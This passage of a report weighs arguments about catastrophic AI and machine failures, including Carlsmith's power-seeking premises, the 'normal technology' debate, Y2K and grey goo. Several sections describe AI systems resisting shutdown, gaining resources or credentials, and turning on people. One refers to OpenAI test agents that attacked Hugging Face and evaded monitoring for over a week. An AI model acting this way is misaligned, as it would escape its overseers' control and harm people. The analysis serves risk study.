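*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) applies Perrow's theory to the companies that develop AI and argues that AI is harder to make safe than a nuclear reactor. Nuclear engineers have a well-tested theory of how reactors work and can stress-test each component, but nobody has a comparable theory of why a large AI model behaves as it does. Serious flaws can also stay hidden for years. For example, KataGo plays the board game Go far better than people do, but researchers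 found a weakness that let amateurs beat it consistently.

They also describe an accident at OpenAI, where researchers were training a model to write helpful, uplifting text by giving it a numerical reward for good answers. While tidying the code, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. The model trained overnight towards the opposite goal and produced hateful and sexually explicit text.

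That mistake did no serious harm. Perrow's theory explains why accidents happen in complex systems, but not why a faulty model would control anything dangerous, so it cannot explain how a similar mistake would kill thousands of people. To fill this gap, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that competition will push companies and armed forces to hand more control to AI systems, and that a dangerous model would be almost impossible to recall once it had leaked, because anyone could copy it. The case for catastrophe therefore depends on how much control people hand over and how well developers guard their models, as well as on how often accidents happen.

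They argue that slowing competition would not be enough. The *Challenger* space shuttle broke apart in 1986, after the space race had largely ended, and the Soviet state ran the Chernobyl reactor that exploded the same year without commercial rivals. They recommend that developers expect some accidents and focus on keeping them small, through staged release, several kinds of safeguard and looser connections between systems. They also recommend the habits of high-reliability organisations, but warn that these are "not a panacea" because AI may fail in new ways.

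### Freak accidents or ignored warnings

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people usually knew about the hazard before a disaster, but their organisations had reasons not to act. (AUC measures how accurately a model classifies things.) They reject the idea that disasters are freak events caused by unforeseeable interactions. Engineers repeatedly warned that cold weather made the *Challenger* launch riskier. Silicon Valley Bank ran an internal test showing that rising interest rates would hurt it, then changed the test's assumptions. About two and a half years later, rates had risen and the bank collapsed.

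If they are right, a more accurate AI model or a higher score on a safety test will do little good unless someone has the authority to delay a release. Kroll and colleagues point to large technology companies, where engineers and managers agree on how much downtime a service may have. A service with a 99.9 percent uptime target, for example, may be down for about 43 minutes a month. Once it has used up that allowance, the company postpones new features until the service is reliable again. Kroll and colleagues caution that this works only if the company's leaders commit in advance to putting a long-term reputation for reliability ahead of the pressure to release products. Where safety and profit conflict, they expect outside pressure such as regulation to be necessary.

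Some of the machine failures described earlier fit their argument well. Boeing had seen one of its pilots respond too slowly in a simulator, and an OpenAI team noticed its agents exchanging messages weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Other failures fit Perrow's better. The alarm software in the 2003 blackout had run for more than three million hours without the fault appearing, so nobody had a warning to act on.

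Hindsight also makes Kroll and colleagues' argument look stronger. After a disaster, investigators search for warnings, and in a large organisation they nearly always find some. Judging how useful such warnings are would also require counting similar warnings that no disaster followed, which *Unsafe at any AUC* does not attempt.

Kroll and colleagues also decline to discuss risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, or from hypothetical future inventions, because they think this framing draws attention away from the organisations and incentives that turn a hazard into harm. That is a reason to study organisations, but it doesn't show that future AI systems will be harmless, or that they couldn't make matters worse by resisting the people who try to correct them.

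### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is mainly concerned with AI systems that actively resist human efforts to contain them. A crashed aircraft or a contaminated site does passive damage, and radioactive dust, though hard to clean up, does not try to spread. An AI system with a harmful goal might try to gain money and computers and to avoid being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. It could therefore gain control of more hazards than the one people gave it to control.

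Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, divided the route to catastrophe into six premises. They concern AI systems with three properties. The systems outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand what gaining power over people would let them do. He estimated the probability that each premise would come true by 2070, assuming that the ones before it had:

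| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than about $1 trillion in damage altogether | 65% | 14% |
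| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last premise is a judgement about values. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. Such an event need not kill everyone, so the 5 percent is not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

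The fourth row is the most relevant to machine failures as disasters. By Carlsmith's estimates, there is about a 14 percent chance that power-seeking AI will cause more than $1 trillion in damage by 2070. One trillion dollars is ten times the threshold for a major disaster, although he combines the damage from many systems and events. Someone who accepts his first four premises but rejects the fifth would expect extremely expensive failures from which humanity recovers.

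Carlsmith gave the third premise a probability of only 40 percent because he saw strong considerations on both sides. Developers select models by how they behave in training and do not directly control the goals the models acquire. On the other hand, a system only needs to behave acceptably in the situations it meets, even if its goals are imperfect, and people can limit both its abilities and those situations.

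He based his 40 percent estimate for the fifth premise on how people might respond. Early failures would warn governments and companies, which could then correct the problem. They might still fail if AI improved very quickly, if safer systems performed worse than risky ones, or if a system behaved well for years and then turned against people once it expected to succeed.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, without giving new figures for the separate premises. Small changes to those figures would be enough for such an increase. Raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15 percent of its value, for example from 65 to 75 percent or from 40 to 46 percent, would double the overall estimate.

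### Does multiplying the steps distort the answer?

Some critics think this method produces numbers that are too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, calls the error the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith discusses three ways it could arise.

People may be reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, and this reluctance lowers the combined probability each time they add one. If a forecaster never goes above 90 percent, six premises that are all certain will yield 53 percent (0.9⁶), and twelve will yield 28 percent.

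Forecasters may also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when they estimate each later one. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI systems are hard to control, and that two later premises are both true if the systems are hard to control and both false otherwise. The chance that both later premises are true is then 50 percent, but a forecaster who gives each of them 50 percent and multiplies gets 25 percent.

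Finally, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this point and treats his figure as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. To reduce the other two errors, he restated the argument with fewer premises and asked how likely things were to go well. But he notes that a forecaster who estimates the risk directly, without working through the steps, may overlook how many things have to go wrong.

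Carlsmith first estimated a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the online post where he asked for feedback, restated this as about 95 percent confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by then. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland and Carlsmith discussed whether to estimate the chance of a good future instead. Carlsmith thought this too broad, because the answer would also depend on misuse of AI, other global dangers and the chance of a mediocre future.

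The opposite complaint is that all six numbers are guesses, because there is no record of similar events from which to calculate them. Multiplying six guesses gives a result no more reliable than a single guess. Carlsmith calls his own estimate "highly-unstable". He admits that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, and that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it. When Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to assess the same argument, their estimates ranged from far below one in a million to more than 75 percent.

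The premises still help identify where two people disagree and what evidence might change their minds. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) examined claims closely related to Carlsmith's premises. It found good evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, but no public example of a misaligned system seeking power. Since then, some of OpenAI's agents have acquired access and credentials that might help their group. This is weak evidence for the fourth premise, because the agents were trying to pass a test and did not try to keep them afterward.

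### Many small harms

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that writers on the subject have concentrated too much on sudden disasters, which she calls "decisive". In the best-known example, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, people tell a single, extremely capable AI system to make as many paperclips as possible. The system takes over factories and power plants to get more resources, which make it harder to stop, and kills people because they might switch it off.

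Kasirzadeh's alternative is an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which many AI systems do limited damage in different parts of society. The damage makes each later shock harder to absorb, until society collapses after an event it would otherwise have survived. She compares this to climate change, where no single source of emissions matters much by itself.

She illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040, in which automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos have left people unable to agree on basic facts, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals have turned poorly secured household devices into botnets. A cyberattack that uses AI then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Governments no longer trust one another, so they cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger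 wars.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and that Covid-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become a global one. The pandemic supports her point about speed but is weaker evidence that a collapse could be permanent, because economies and supply chains largely recovered within a few years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) adopts her distinction between decisive and accumulative risks, but cites earlier research that estimated the probability of an irrecoverable collapse to be extremely low.

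Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is real, so a simpler model would only hide it. She adds that regulators could watch for warning signs, as financial regulators do, but acknowledges that researchers still need to identify those signs and test the idea in simulations. Until they do, almost any bad news about AI can seem to support the accumulative view, and it is hard to say what would count against it.

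The story also mixes failures with deliberate acts. Criminals build the botnets, propagandists make the fake videos, and someone attacks the power grids. The story is better evidence that societies need general resilience than that malfunctioning machines are dangerous.

### Manheim's fragile world

Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, describes how civilisation could collapse without an attacker or AI. He starts from another of Bostrom's ideas, that most inventions are helpful or mixed but one could by default destroy the civilisation that makes it. Manheim argues that the helpful and mixed inventions may be enough to cause a collapse. As useful technologies accumulate and come to depend on one another, a failure in one can bring down more of the others.

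If a system needs every one of its N parts, and part i fails with probability Fᵢ independently of the rest, then:

chance that the system fails = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N)

If each part has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year, a system with 100 parts has about a 10 percent chance of failing that year, and one with 1,000 parts has about a 63 percent chance. Manheim gives the example of farms, which once depended on a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and neighbours could lend replacements. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, computer chips, remote servers and ordering software, and farms across a whole country may rely on the same suppliers.

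People often do not know that they depend on a shared part. Carmakers had tried to protect their supply chains, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which the disaster had shut down.

Manheim expects companies to spend too little on preventing such failures, because a bankrupt company loses only what it owns, while its customers and their customers bear the remaining losses. He also argues that moderate spending on safety can be dangerous because it makes failures rarer. People then keep adding connections for longer before something breaks, and more breaks at once when it does. By then they may have discarded the older machines and lost the skills to use them.

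He concludes that if technological development continues indefinitely, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. He says the hypothesis would be refuted if new technology makes every critical system sturdier as well as more efficient, if society becomes rich enough to afford plenty of backups, or if engineers learn to find weak points before they cause trouble.

The conclusion is less alarming than it sounds because of the word "indefinitely". Even a constant yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would make collapse almost certain over 50,000 years, but the risk over a century would be only about 1 percent. Manheim thinks the risk is growing, but he doesn't say how fast. His formula also exaggerates the danger for any system that can manage without some of its parts, as airliners did during the FAA ground stop. Stronger connections can also make a system safer, as Korkali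 and colleagues found for power grids. The paint case shows that hidden dependence is real, but cars in other colours remained available.

### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known sceptical account in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades.

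Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products that use them, and adopting those products. Better methods may arrive quickly, but adoption is slow because people have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for about 40 years, until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around them. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it. Failures like that make hospitals and regulators more cautious.

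This is also their answer to the paperclip story. A company would not give a system control of factories and power plants unless the system had first shown good judgement in less important work, and one that took instructions so literally would fail long before then. They expect people to keep control with ordinary engineering methods, such as giving a system only the access it needs, monitoring it and building in automatic shut-offs.

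Narayanan and Kapoor take accidents, misuse, inequality and concentrated power seriously. They call catastrophe from an AI system with harmful goals a "speculative" risk, because people are uncertain about how the world works as well as about chance outcomes. They argue that probability estimates for such a risk are too unreliable to justify drastic policies, and would rather make society more resilient, which helps against many dangers at once.

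### Is extinction within reach?

In the 2025 RAND Corporation study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined three ways AI might kill everyone. They started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample.

They judged that nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, even if an AI system detonated all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are so numerous and widely spread that some would survive the explosions, the fallout and the loss of harvests. Engineered diseases were more worrying, but a germ that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave about 800,000 people alive. Extinction would then require finding the survivors, including those in isolated places. The third scenario was geoengineering, or deliberate change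 to the climate. Some industrial gases trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide, and a large enough quantity could make the planet uninhabitable. Producing that much would be an enormous industrial project that people would have many chances to notice.

The researchers could not rule out extinction by disease or geoengineering. But they concluded that to cause extinction, an AI system would need to aim for it, gain control of important physical equipment, deceive or persuade people into helping, and keep operating after its human maintainers were dead. An ordinary malfunction would meet none of these conditions, so the study is strong evidence against extinction by simple accident.

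The study is much less reassuring about smaller catastrophes, because a nuclear war or an engineered disease could kill hundreds of millions of people without causing extinction. It is also not a direct answer to Carlsmith's argument, since people can lose power permanently without dying out.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad criticises two claims that are often used to argue for catastrophe. One is the "singularity hypothesis", the idea that AI systems will design better AI systems, which will design still better ones, until they far surpass people. Thorstad replies that research usually gets harder as it advances. Keeping computer chips improving at the same rate took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Improving AI may also take more and more effort, or progress may stall because of a shortage of something else, such as electricity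 or data.

Supporters can answer that AI systems might do the research themselves, in which case the supply of researchers could also grow very quickly. The objection only partly applies to Carlsmith's argument, which does not require a sudden leap in ability. He worries that people might fail to correct their systems even if AI advances gradually.

Thorstad's other criticism, about power-seeking, applies more directly to Carlsmith's argument. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in certain simplified mathematical settings, most goals are easier to achieve if an agent keeps more options open. Writers on AI risk have cited such results to support the claim that AI systems will seek power, but Thorstad argues that the results do not establish it. Keeping options open in a simple model is very different from taking over the world. The proofs also consider all possible goals,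 whereas developers train their systems towards particular ones. If he is right, these results give little support to Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises, which would need other evidence.

### Where the two sides part

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, lists six claims by Narayanan and Kapoor that it rejects. Two of these are that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits on how fast it can improve.

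The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face weakens the argument from slow adoption. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, before any customer had adopted the models. Even if people are slow to put systems under AI control, an agent can reach systems through a network connection. But the attack was small, and it does not show that agents could take over the well-guarded systems on which many lives depend.

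A second dispute is whether people can control AI systems that have the wrong goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think that monitoring, restricted access and shut-offs can be sufficient, while the AI Futures Project does not. OpenAI's experience gives some support to both views, because its monitoring missed the attack for more than a week, but the missing safeguards were ordinary ones that the company could add afterwards. This experience shows little about systems capable enough to hide what they are doing, the case that most worries Carlsmith.

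They also disagree about how capable AI could become. The AI Futures Project rejects the view that "superintelligence", or AI far beyond human ability, is close to meaningless or impossible. *AI is not normal technology*, another reply, argues that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions have already failed or soon will, including their prediction that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. That counts against the spirit of the prediction, but giving to charity isn't clearly against the giver's interests.

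*AI is not normal technology* names biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Making them with AI would be misuse, so part of the argument is not about failures.

The last dispute is about how to treat a danger that nobody has observed. Narayanan and Kapoor want better evidence before governments accept heavy costs or restrict who may develop AI. The AI Futures Project objects to setting aside "speculative" risks and preparing only for those that seem immediate. If the first clear evidence of a danger could itself be a catastrophe, waiting for it is risky. But the same reasoning would justify expensive precautions against any imaginable disaster, so anyone who uses it needs a way to decide which disasters are worth spending money on. Much of this dispute doesn't apply to cheap precautions such as isolating test machines from the internet, which protects a developer against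 both ordinary accidents and agents working against their operators.

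## How have earlier warnings of machine disaster turned out?

Three earlier warnings about machine dangers that nobody had yet observed are old enough to check. The first was that a date fault would disable computers around the world on 1 January 2000. The second was that microscopic machines might copy themselves until they had consumed all life. The third was that a computer acting without human oversight would soon cause a catastrophe.

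### The year 2000 date fault

Computer memory was so expensive in the 1950s and 1960s that programmers stored each year as two digits, such as 65 for 1965. They expected companies to replace the programs long before 2000, but many stayed in use. A program that read 00 as 1900 might calculate that someone born in 1965 was minus 65 years old, or reject a valid bank card as expired.

The fault, often called Y2K, was in ordinary software and automated equipment. People worried about an enormous common-mode failure because a vast number of machines contained the same mistake and a single date would trigger it. In February 1999, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, called it a "worldwide collective crisis" and warned that national emergency planning was only just beginning.

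Forecasts of Y2K failures varied. The research company Gartner expected only some of the failures at midnight and the rest to continue into 2003. Newspapers predicted plane crashes and reactor meltdowns. In *Y2K aftermath*, Robin Guenier (2000) accused the media of inventing such "expert predictions" and said the real risk was date errors in many business systems. The economist John Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that most people thought large organisations in English-speaking countries had fixed the fault in time but expected dire results elsewhere. Governments advised travellers to avoid countries such as Italy and Russia.

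Estimates of world spending on Y2K repairs range from about $300 billion to $500 billion, according to Slate. The US Commerce Department put the American share at about $100 billion, while Gartner put it at $150 billion to $225 billion. Organisations had no common method of counting, and some assumed a dollar for each line of code. The totals also include new computers that companies would have bought a few years later anyway. Even so, the lowest world estimate is three times the $100 billion threshold for a major disaster. The money was spent on prevention, so it doesn't count as damage, but it shows that responding to a warning can cost as much as a disaster.

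### What failed in January 2000

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists hundreds of failures, which the committee could not check first-hand. An American spy satellite system lost some of its capability. About $50 million in payments from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, arrived a day late, and 800 slot machines shut down in Delaware. A boiler pump failure left 8,900 people without heat in Russia's far east, and a fault at a Ukrainian nuclear plant cut its output by 45 percent.

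Some of the harm came from the repairs. A telephone company updated its software to handle the new dates and introduced so many errors into Milwaukee's directory that the company had to reprint part of it. Lamonts Apparel, a chain of 38 department stores, filed for bankruptcy and partly blamed the unexpected cost of fixing its computers.

One of the more serious failures came to light in May 2000, after the committee had disbanded. Software at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, had miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and given 154 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

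Nobody has established a death toll for the date fault, and no documented failure came near the threshold for a severe incident. The committee found that most of the problems were minor, local and brief.

### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

The Senate committee judged the spending necessary. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations had helped to set up, said the repairs had averted significant disruption in many parts of the world. Guenier compared the spending to fire insurance and thought that organisations that had done little were lucky. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) concluded that most of the money had been unproductive or at least misdirected.

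A quiet New Year cannot settle this, because it would follow both from successful repairs and from a danger that was never serious. People often call this the prevention paradox: a warning that leads to effective action looks false afterwards. (The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, who introduced the term in 1981, meant something else, that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person in it.)

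A simple calculation shows how little the quiet New Year proves by itself. Suppose someone thought there was a 50 percent chance that the fault would cause a disaster if nobody repaired it, and a 90 percent chance that repairs would prevent that disaster. After a quiet New Year, the probability that the danger had been real is:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.47

The estimate falls by only three percentage points. A country that made no repairs would be a much better test, because a real danger should have caused a disaster there.

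Some countries came fairly close to that. Russia, China and small African nations spent little and had few problems, according to The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise*. But the comparison has several limits:

- Many of these countries made late repairs. The committee thought that observers had underestimated the work done in November and December 1999, when latecomers could borrow tools and experience from the countries that had started early.
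- Others used stopgaps. They set computer clocks back, ran equipment by hand or kept extra staff on duty overnight.
- They depended less on computers. The United States alone had about a quarter of the world's computers, and its systems were more closely connected.
- Some problems stayed hidden. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said many people abroad were simply embarrassed, according to the Deseret News.

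A failed payroll program might have gone unreported out of embarrassment, but no government could have hidden a national blackout or the collapse of its banks. The comparison is therefore good evidence that late repairs and stopgaps were enough to avoid a disaster in less computerised countries, but weaker evidence about what would have happened in the United States without repairs.

Comparing users of the same software avoids some of these difficulties. American shops that had not installed a free upgrade to their card-payment software charged customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland that had skipped an upgrade could not open its accounts. Repairs did prevent failures, but the failures in these cases were only a nuisance. These cases may understate the danger, because most organisations repaired their most important systems first.

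The evidence that forecasters overstated the physical danger is stronger. In late 1998 and early 1999, they expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as pumps and lifts, to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001 percent. Among a million chips, that is 10 failures instead of 20,000 to 30,000. Repairs are unlikely to explain such a large gap, which suggests that the early figure was wrong.

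Business software also had an early test. Quiggin noted in *An echo of Y2K* (2009) that many organisations began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, well before they had finished their repairs. Their accounting programs already had to handle dates in 2000, so widespread serious faults should have started to appear then. He complained that decision-makers relied on anecdotes and on consultants who stood to profit, and that nobody made a serious scientific study of the problem.

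The repairs probably prevented many business failures, but not a catastrophe. Better testing in 1998 could probably have saved much of the money.

### Machines that copy themselves

Unlike the warning about the date fault, the warning about self-copying machines had no deadline after which people could count the failures. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", machines about the size of a large molecule or a small cell that would build products atom by atom. Some could also copy themselves. He warned that tough artificial bacteria might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the "grey goo" problem, and Drexler thought a laboratory accident could be enough to cause it.

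The idea reached a much wider audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He argued that a machine or organism that can copy itself is more dangerous than a bomb, which explodes only once. Joy urged researchers to "relinquish" dangerous lines of work, and the campaign group ETC later called for a halt to all nanotechnology research, according to Hughes (2007) in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*.

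Robert Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how fast such machines could consume all living things. With nothing to hold them back, their total mass would grow exponentially:

mass after time t = starting mass × e^(t/τ)

Freitas estimated that the simplest suitable machine would need about 70 million atoms and would take 100 seconds to copy itself. One such machine and its copies would turn all the carbon in living things into more copies in 76 times that period, or a little over two hours.

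Physical limits would make the process much slower. Machines drifting on the wind from one laboratory would need nearly a month to reach the whole planet. Releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites would cut this to about 40 minutes, but such a release would have to be deliberate.

Heat is a stricter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules, a few times as much as burning a kilogram of wood. If the machines worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only 4°C, they would need about 20 months to finish. Working faster would make them hotter and easier to detect. The last doubling alone would have to take about 12 days to avoid boiling the water in the organisms they were consuming.

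The result depends on that assumption about energy. If the machines released only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, they could complete the last doubling in about 1,000 seconds without boiling anything. Freitas knew of no design this efficient, and living things release about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon they fix.

He was less reassuring about airborne machines, calculating that solar-powered dust that fed on carbon dioxide could block all sunlight in about two days, with only three and a half hours between the first 1 percent of dimming and complete darkness. He hoped that sensitive dust monitors could give an earlier warning. He also thought that machines able to eat all kinds of living matter were "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident", because designing them would take a long and deliberate effort. He still recommended satellite monitoring of the Earth's surface and an immediate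 moratorium on building self-copying machines that could forage for themselves.

Freitas's proposed defences included swarms of protective machines, and Joy objected that such a shield would itself be dangerous. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Ralph Merkle replied that a ban on research would fail and mainly slow the responsible groups that might develop defences.

### Why experts stopped worrying about grey goo

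Freitas's limits gave defenders more time, but they didn't explain why anyone would build the machines. In their 2004 paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that a manufacturer would do better with a small, stationary factory that relied on supplied materials and outside instructions. Such a factory could build a second, and the two could build two more, so production could still grow exponentially. None of the factories would have to move around, find its own materials or carry its own plans. Those abilities would make the machines harder to design and less efficient without improving the products.

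Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction" but still had serious concerns about advanced nanotechnology. One was that people might use it to make powerful weapons that did not copy themselves, which would be misuse rather than a failure. In July 2004, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering in Britain also judged self-copying machines too distant to concern regulators.

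None of this proved grey goo impossible, and Drexler and Phoenix accepted that the laws of physics allow it. The chemist Richard Smalley had argued in 2001 that assemblers could never work, but Drexler disputed this. Experts could set the danger aside without settling whether assemblers could work, because nobody had a good reason to build a machine that could cause grey goo and one was very unlikely to arise by accident.

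Nobody has built such a machine since, so there have been no deaths or damage. This is not evidence of what would happen if someone did build one. The warning itself did some harm. In the later edition of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler wrote that a misreading of his book had made molecular manufacturing a taboo subject in the United States for a decade.

The argument about motive is much weaker for AI agents. Companies have no reason to build an agent that copies itself onto strangers' computers, but they have strong commercial reasons to build agents that are good at programming and getting round obstacles. An agent with those skills might be able to copy itself even though nobody designed it to.

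### Wallach and Allen's prediction

In their 2009 book *Moral Machines*, the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen predicted that within a few years a computer system would cause a catastrophic incident by making a decision without human oversight. They argued that engineers were giving machines more freedom to act but no ability to recognise wrong actions. Wallach returned to this argument in *Engineering for Responsibility*, a 2013 talk, quoting the computer scientist Rosalind Picard's view that a machine with greater freedom will need more moral standards.

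Several later events might seem to fulfil the prediction. All except the death of Elaine Herzberg are described earlier in this report. An Uber test car hit her in Arizona in March 2018 while its safety driver was not watching the road.

| Event | Years after 2009 | Deaths | Cost | Degree of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | 1 | none known | about $1 trillion in share value, mostly regained within minutes | automated trading programs |
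| Knight Capital, 2012 | 3 | 0 | more than $460 million | automated system; staff present |
| Uber test car, 2018 | 9 | 1 | – | autonomous system; safety driver present |
| 737 MAX crashes, 2018–19 | 9 to 10 | 346 | $18.6 billion for Boeing | automated system; pilots present |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | 17 | 0 | none published | autonomous agents |

The Flash Crash is the best candidate among the events that happened soon enough, but its trading programs followed fixed rules and most of the loss was temporary. The 737 MAX crashes did lasting harm, but they came nine years later, which is long for "a few" years, and MCAS also followed a fixed rule. OpenAI's agents best fit the description of the machine, but they came 17 years later and did far less harm.

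On a strict reading, no event has met the prediction. Machines that followed simple rules caused the large losses, while those that selected their own actions have so far caused small ones. Wallach and Allen may still be right about the danger of giving machines freedom without judgement, but they seem to have expected the harm too soon, perhaps because companies were slower to give machines that freedom than the two had assumed.

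### Forecasts that cannot fail

Wallach and Allen's prediction is hard to refute because it did not say how large a catastrophe had to be. A supporter could say that the Flash Crash fulfilled it or, if someone rejected that example, ask for a few more years. Gangu's 2018 claim that the risks from intelligent devices would "soon" surpass those of natural disasters is just as hard to refute.

Amodei's botnet warning is more precise because it gives both a period and an amount of damage. But it gives no probability, so it may be correct even if nothing happens by September 2027. Even if he had given one, a year without such damage would be strong evidence against his warning only if he had called the damage very likely.

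A warning without a date can be useful if it describes the danger in enough detail. Drexler never said when grey goo might appear, but he explained what the machines would be made of and how they would spread. That detail let Freitas calculate their limits and let Drexler work out that manufacturers wouldn't need them.

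## How likely is a failure of this size?

No machine failure has yet cost $100 billion, so the frequency of such failures can't be estimated by counting past ones. The costliest so far, the 737 MAX crashes and the Microsoft outage, each cost less than a fifth of that. Estimating the probability therefore requires extrapolating from smaller losses, using an insurer's scenario or asking forecasters, and the resulting estimates can differ by a factor of several hundred.

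### Extending the record of past losses

When losses have a heavy tail, analysts often describe them with a formula called a power law:

failures per year that cost more than x = N × (x / $1 billion)^(−α)

N is the number of failures per year that cost at least $1 billion. The exponent α (alpha) sets how quickly failures become rarer as the losses grow. Suppose N is 2, the 2026 figure if we count only the Microsoft outage and the FAA ground stop. If α is 1, a loss 100 times larger is 100 times rarer, so a $100 billion failure happens about once every 50 years. If α is 2, such a failure is 10,000 times rarer and happens about once every 5,000 years.

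| Exponent (α) | Average wait for $10 billion | For $100 billion | For $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.5 years | 13 years | about 300 years |
| 1 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 1.3 | 10 years | 200 years | about 80,000 years |
| 2 | 50 years | 5,000 years | 50 million years |

An error in the exponent matters more the further the estimate goes beyond the record. The waits in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 20 for a $10 billion failure, but by about 160,000 for a $10 trillion one. An error in N matters much less. If only one failure a year cost $1 billion, every wait in the table would double. The waits are averages, so a failure that happens once every 50 years on average has about an 18 percent chance of happening in any given decade.

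Recent outages are some evidence against an exponent α as high as 2. The CrowdStrike update and the Microsoft outage each cost at least $5.4 billion and came less than three years apart. If failures costing at least $1 billion happen twice a year on average, the chance of two or more costing at least $5.4 billion in three years is about 30 percent with α at 1, but only 2 percent with α at 2. This test is biased because it uses three years already known to contain large outages.

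### Exponents for blackouts and cyber losses

*Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* gives a power-law exponent of 1 for the power lost in North American blackouts from 1984 to 2002. *Load Dependence of Power Outage Statistics* (2018) and *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) both give an exponent of about 1.3 for the number of customers affected by blackouts in the United States.

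*Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) lists power-law exponents of 1.6 to 1.8 for New Zealand, Sweden, Norway and China. These seem to describe how many blackouts are close to a given size, not how many exceed it. Subtracting 1 makes them comparable with the others, at 0.6 to 0.8.

The exponent also changes with seasonal demand. *Load Dependence of Power Outage Statistics* reports 1.22 for peak demand in summer and 1.74 for off-peak demand in winter. At those values, a blackout 100 times larger than another is about 275 times rarer in summer and about 3,000 times rarer in winter. This difference fits the earlier account of how cascades grow, because a heavily loaded grid has less spare capacity to absorb a failure.

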